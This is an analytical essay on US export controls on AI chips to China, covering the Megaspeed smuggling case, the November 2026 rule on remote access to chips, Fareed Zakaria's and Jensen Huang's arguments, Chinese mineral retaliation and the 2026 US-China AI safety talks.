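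McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how Megaspeed acquired AI chips after the Commerce Department blocked their sale in October 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks after the ban, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, to a new one in Singapore. Four days later, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But it won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers could ship them without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia put the company on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

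Chinese companies can use chips over the internet without bringing them into China. Megaspeed sells them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The controls restricted chip shipments but mostly did not limit who could use the chips over the internet, a gap that members of Congress had complained about for at least a year.

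The administration moved to close it in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,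 to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same arithmetic speed, nearly three times the limit. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single network, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. That would be adequate for answering users' questions, but of little use for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data during training.

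McGuire thinks the rule closes "a major loophole" and that better enforcement can deal with much of the rest. He points to another gap, which is that American companies are still allowed to sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. He also expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of 2026, one of which would stop ASML from selling China the most advanced of its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.

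Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, sees the same expansion as a sign of failure. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that controls on compute can't work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy into the controls". He is right that the controls have kept expanding. Washington began in 2022 with chips sold to China, then added dozens of countries through which chips might travel, and now regulates the customers of data centres in Malaysia. The controls may still keep most chips out of China. Zakaria was right that some get through, but nobody has established how many. When senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he did not give them a number.

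### Did the controls backfire?

Huang had argued against the controls in a CNN interview with Zakaria in July 2025. When Zakaria asked him to explain his claim that the policy had backfired, Huang replied that depriving China of technology was only a tactic and did not serve the real goal of American leadership. He said that goal required AI developers everywhere to build on American chips and software, just as the world uses the dollar, and that half of those developers were Chinese.

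Zakaria then asked what would happen if the best American chips allowed the Chinese military and intelligence services "to turbocharge their weapons". Huang answered, "We don't have to worry about that". He said no army would build on a rival's technology, because the rival could cut it off at any time, and China already had plenty of its own supercomputers. Zakaria did not press him and next asked whether it mattered which country got there first.

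Huang's answer is weak. The risk of being cut off is a good reason to keep American chips out of a missile that needs spare parts for twenty years, but it matters much less for training a model, which still works after the supply of chips stops. The answer also undermines Huang's main argument. If the Chinese army can't rely on American chips because Washington might withhold them, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have the same reason to look elsewhere. Taipei Times (2025) called his view "optimistic thinking" and expected it to persuade few people in Washington. Tian (2026) argues in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* that public evidence of harm to American security is growing.

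Huang also had a large commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia might have sold the chips that were barred from China. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list the month before the interview, though Zakaria did not ask about smuggling. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and returned as chief executive 11 days later. He told senators that he probably became aware around 2025 that some of Nvidia's chips might be reaching China illegally, and that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting any.

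Zakaria also told Huang that he had asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, whether the bans were counterproductive because they had spurred China to develop its own high-end industry, and that Gates had said yes. Huang agreed, and compared the effect with that of China's restrictions on rare earths, which had sent American companies looking for other supplies. Zakaria remarked that the Chinese must respond to restrictions as the Americans had. Benzinga's *Bill Gates Slams Trump's Tariffs* reports that Gates made much the same point in a CNN interview, where he said the bans had forced the Chinese to go "full speed ahead" in making chips and that they were "making great progress".

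Washington soon tried Huang's alternative. In April 2025 the Trump administration had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the October 2023 limits. It reversed that decision within days of the interview. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which according to Fortune (2025) turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with the government taking 25 percent, PBS reported. The H200 is still well short of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, which remained banned.

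China did not respond as Huang had hoped. Washington approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why. In November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. That is as many chips as Bloomberg expected Huawei to make in all of 2026, and each is at least as powerful as Huawei's best chip of 2025.

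By turning away so much computing power, Beijing has shown that it will accept a shortage now to gain independence later. Rhodium Group had warned of this in *Back to the Future*, when Trump released the H20. It judged that Biden's controls had "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but that Beijing would no longer cooperate with a plan to keep it dependent on American chips. Gates and Zakaria may well be right that the bans strengthened that drive, but lifting some of them did not reverse it, and it began long before 2022. Mueller cites the $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024, which was the third such fund. The first dates from 2014.

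The reversals also show how much depends on the purpose of the controls. A defence of Trump's looser policy published by Brookings argues that controls seem to have had limited effect and would hand the top of the world's biggest chip market to Chinese suppliers. It noted that the Chinese company Zhipu had built its latest model with Huawei's chips and priced it far below comparable American ones. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, by contrast, Bresnick (2026) considers the relaxation the most worrying part of Trump's technology policy and fears that it trades a lasting advantage for short-term calm. He had earlier written with Jack Corrigan that Washington could not control the inventiveness of Chinese developers. The two positions are consistent, because inventive developers will achieve more if they have more chips.

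### What does a gap of a few months mean?

Zakaria's estimate of the gap between the two countries' models has held up well. Raschka and Mozilla estimate that the best Chinese open-weight models are three to four months behind. Their estimates may understate the gap, and they cover only released models, but they are closer to "several months" than to a year.

The gap in computing power is much larger than that. If the leading companies quadruple the compute behind their best models every year and nothing else affects quality, a rival with a tenth as much compute would be about 20 months behind, and one with a fiftieth would be almost three years behind. Since the real lag is three or four months, something must be making up most of the difference.

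Part of the explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. A Chinese laboratory can read published research, see which approaches worked and train on the answers of American models. It can also use rented and smuggled chips, which do not appear in Huawei's output. And a country with few chips can concentrate them in one or two laboratories, giving those enough for a competitive model while others go without. McGuire told ChinaTalk that China might be able to support one real competitor in its home market this way. He expected the shortage to worsen for the models of 2028 and 2029, as demand for compute outgrew China's ability to make chips. On his view, a small gap today is what one would expect before the controls take full effect, whereas Zakaria sees it as evidence that Chinese engineers have found ways around the controls and will find more.

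If the older-chips argument were right and China had been cut off from American chips, its models should have started to fall further behind as its existing stock aged. They haven't so far. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and Chinese models are no further behind now. That supports Zakaria's view, but less than it seems to, because China was never actually cut off. Chinese companies could buy H20s for most of the period and H200s for part of 2026, and they could rent better chips abroad throughout.

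The benefit of the controls is the difference between China's position with them and its position without them. Zakaria instead measures it by the number of months China trails. If Chinese laboratories would have drawn level with unlimited Nvidia chips, the controls have delayed them by three or four months. The delay is longer if they would have pulled ahead, and shorter if they would have trailed anyway for lack of money or experience. The November 2026 rule should make this easier to judge, provided Washington enforces it and Beijing keeps refusing the H200. Chinese laboratories would then have to train their next models mainly on Huawei's chips and whatever American ones they already own.

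## What does Zakaria think the controls cost, and is he right?

Zakaria's second policy question was whether keeping China a few months behind is worth the downsides. In his February 2025 commentary on CNN, he named three: Chinese retaliation, weaker competition for American technology companies, and an AI arms race without limits. He left the question open but plainly doubted that the gain was worth it.

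He also treated export controls and "a decoupled global economy" as the same thing. Controls on AI chips are only one part of decoupling, which also includes tariffs, investment bans and closed car markets. These other measures account for some of the costs he lists.

### Chinese retaliation

China had already started limiting America's access to "key materials that it needs for high technology" when Zakaria said it would. On 3 July 2023, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August. This was nine months after the first chip controls and three days after the Netherlands published limits on sales of ASML's machines. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and night-vision equipment. China produced about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Commerce Department tightened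 the chip controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The damage from these bans was modest. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, a tiny fraction of its output. American buyers also still got antimony through Thailand and Mexico despite the ban. Zakaria points out that sanctions on Russia failed to stop goods getting through, and the same is true of Chinese sanctions.

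China's curbs on rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors and missiles, hurt far more. They began as a response to tariffs. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. In May Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. That month China promised in Geneva to lift its retaliatory measures, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), but magnets stayed scarce. Washington then stopped sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted that ban in July as part of a deal to restore the supply of magnets.

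The cause of the next round is less clear. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its control list and claimed authority over foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. China was responding to an export control, but one that reached well beyond AI chips, and both governments were also seeking leverage before Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. At that meeting, the two sides suspended the new measures for a year. China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). But the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that the administration was still raising concerns about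 rare earths after the Beijing summit of May 2026.

Zakaria was therefore right to expect retaliation, but the chip controls caused the smaller part of it. He missed that Beijing could use its hold on minerals to get the chip controls loosened, which should worry supporters of the controls more than the price of gallium. Beijing did this in 2025, after tightening that hold in response to tariffs. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the return of Nvidia's H20 to the Chinese market that July was part of the agreement on magnets.

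Supporters of the controls can reply that the United States would be vulnerable to Chinese mineral restrictions even if it sold China every chip China wanted. China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. By Zakaria's own reasoning in 2020, a supplier that carries out a threat to cut off a customer pushes that customer to learn to manage without it. That should eventually weaken China's hold on minerals, but mines and refineries take years to build, and American factories need rare-earth magnets in the meantime.

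On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, computing clusters and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). AsiaOne reported that the draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use such a model through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk. American developers would lose little under these terms, because most of what they take from China is published models and methods. They would lose much more if Beijing dropped the exemption.

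### Lost competition

Zakaria considers the second cost, weaker competition, more important than retaliation. He argued that in a divided world economy, American technology companies would no longer have to compete with the best. He asked whether Tesla would "innovate at the highest levels" if it did not face its strongest Chinese rival, presumably the carmaker BYD.

The principle is sound, and China's own car industry illustrates it. Beijing let Tesla open a wholly owned factory in Shanghai in 2019, and local companies had to improve to keep their customers. By 2025 BYD was selling more battery-electric cars worldwide than Tesla. But other measures keep BYD out of the United States, and Washington could repeal them without loosening the chip controls. Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent in 2024, and in January 2025 his Commerce Department banned Chinese software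 and hardware from internet-connected cars.

The export rules do the opposite, keeping Nvidia's best products out of China and so sheltering Huawei from its strongest rival. Zakaria's Tesla argument implies that this should make Huawei lazy, but he thinks the bans have made Chinese chip makers more inventive. Both claims can be true, because Huawei's customers know what Nvidia's chips can do and the state is pressing for something as good, whereas a carmaker behind a high tariff may feel no such pressure. Still, competition is evidently not the only thing that makes companies innovate.

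American AI developers still face Chinese competition. Any American company can download a Chinese open-weight model and compare it with OpenAI's paid models. The controls would reduce this competition only by making Chinese models worse, which is what the controls are meant to do. A better economic argument, which Zakaria did not make in the commentary, is that Nvidia funds research from its sales and has lost some of its largest customers.

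Zakaria's guests discussed closed markets on CNN on 17 May 2026, two days after Trump left Beijing. Jessica Chen Weiss, a professor of China studies at Johns Hopkins, said that Chinese companies were in many cases ahead of American ones in electric cars and robotics, and that "just keeping them out isn't the solution". Matt Pottinger wanted to keep Chinese investment out. He cited a French report that it had destroyed jobs in Europe, and said China was "a predatory system", unlike Japan. Weiss has the stronger argument on innovation, but even if she is right about cars and robots, it doesn't follow that the United States should sell China AI chips. Pottinger treated chip sales as a separate trap, and warned Trump against "giving China a leg up on A.I."

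### An arms race without guardrails

Zakaria fears the third harm most. He said cutting technology ties would put AI at the centre of a global arms race, "totally unregulated and unconstrained", in which the US and China would build AI into all their military systems, including nuclear weapons.

He did not explain why decoupling would do this, but the most likely reason is distrust. If Washington openly tries to keep China behind, Beijing may see any American proposal for limits as another attempt to hold it back, and with fewer ties it has less to lose by refusing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts part of this argument. He thinks China will never agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, but he concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, because the threat could bring Beijing to a mutual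 deal.

Supporters of the controls argue the opposite, that a secure lead gives the United States time to be careful. A laboratory a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a dangerous model before releasing it, while one only three months ahead would fall behind if it did the same.

Events count against the strong form of Zakaria's claim. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after the second round of chip controls. That November, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Zakaria did not mention this agreement when he gave his warning about nuclear weapons eleven weeks later. The agreement had no means of checking compliance and covered only the decision to fire. A president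 could comply with it and still make a terrible decision by relying on faulty AI to judge whether missiles were on their way.

The talks lapsed when Trump returned to office, then resumed in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, thought this might prove the most important result of the visit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, he traced the agreement to alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that terrorists and criminals could use for cyberattacks. Four months later, Stan (2026) observed in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing and that the chips Washington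 had licensed were still not shipping.

In September the leaders agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said before the next summit that he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

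Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions.

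Washington announced its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies three days before that meeting, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. If chip controls ruled out agreement on AI, the effect should have been visible then. Disputes over chips and export controls remained, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but the two leaders still talked about AI.

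A weaker form of Zakaria's claim may be true. Lonergan points out that the 2026 agreements have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The controls might be one reason the two sides have got no further. According to Reuters reporting cited by Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators now handle most of the AI talks, so a dispute over chips can more easily hold up discussions of safety.

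But the two countries would distrust each other even without the controls. China's latest five-year plan calls for it to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a safety pact could work despite this distrust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. If so, the two governments still need a way to check on each other, and selling more chips would not provide one.

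Zakaria supplied the best evidence against his 2025 argument in his own May 2026 commentary. He praised Trump's friendlier approach to China and warned of "two hostile technological and geopolitical blocs". He wanted the two countries to compete fiercely but work together on AI safety and nuclear stability, and he recalled that Washington and Moscow had kept up arms control talks at moments of intense hostility. The American and Soviet economies were about as decoupled as large economies can be. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from around 1950 until the end of the Cold War, yet in those years the superpowers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests and several treaties limiting missiles because they feared nuclear war.

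Pottinger drew a darker lesson from the same history, comparing Trump's policy to the détente of the 1970s, which he said the Soviet Union had used to back insurgencies around the world. Zakaria put a similar point to Weiss, saying that beneath the détente China was pursuing a "fairly aggressive" policy in the South China Sea and towards Taiwan. She answered that China mainly wants stability, and that steady economic ties help persuade its leaders that they can wait for Taiwan. This is a better argument against decoupling than the one about guardrails. It may even apply to chips, because if China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories that make them.

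The claim about a secure lead has held up no better than Zakaria's. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was treating the lead as a reason to avoid restrictions, while defenders of the claim promise that a lead will make it possible to adopt them. They could fairly answer that a lead of three or four months is not secure and that a president with a two-year lead might act differently, but the controls have not produced such a lead so far.

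Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations who has written a book about Google DeepMind, wants Washington to put safety talks with Beijing ahead of denying it chips. After a visit to China he argued in The New York Times that the chip controls had failed, according to The Wire China. His priorities make sense if AI is as dangerous as Zakaria fears, since a lead of a few months would be poor protection. But it is hard to see what Washington would offer Beijing. If the controls have failed, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them removed, as its refusal of most of the H200s suggests. If they do hurt China, Salib's strategy of bargaining with them looks better than giving them up first. The 2026 talks also suggest that Washington can negotiate on safety while keeping the controls, at least while the agreements remain this modest.

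### Does it matter who leads?

Whether the controls are worth these drawbacks depends on how valuable a lead in AI is. Zakaria has pressed his guests on this more than once. In February 2025, Reid Hoffman answered that the United States should "make artificial intelligence American intelligence", which is an argument for getting other countries to use American models. Chip controls help with that only if they keep Chinese models worse or more expensive than American ones, and many customers have already chosen Chinese models because they are cheap.

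In July, Zakaria asked Jensen Huang on CNN whether it matters if a company that wants AI to help its sales staff uses an American or a Chinese model. He compared AI to electricity, saying that the Soviet Union had used Edison's invention too. Huang replied that "in the final analysis, I don't think it does", though he thought wanting to be the best was in the American spirit. Minutes earlier, he had said that the chip bans were failing to serve the goal of American leadership. If leadership is mainly a matter of national pride, his case for selling chips to China is much weaker and rests largely on Nvidia's interest in selling them.

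The comparison with electricity is also hard to reconcile with Zakaria's third cost. If AI will spread everywhere and it hardly matters who has it first, an arms race over it would be wasteful but not terrifying. But AI powerful enough to make the race terrifying might also make being first matter a great deal. He could answer that the race is dangerous because both governments believe the lead matters, whether or not it does.

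A lead of a few months in AI probably matters little to a sales department, but it can matter a great deal in defending against cyberattacks. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers already use, and the alarm over Mythos shows the kind of threat he meant. A country that gets a model like Mythos three months early can use it to find and repair flaws in its banks and power stations before anyone else can use one to attack them.
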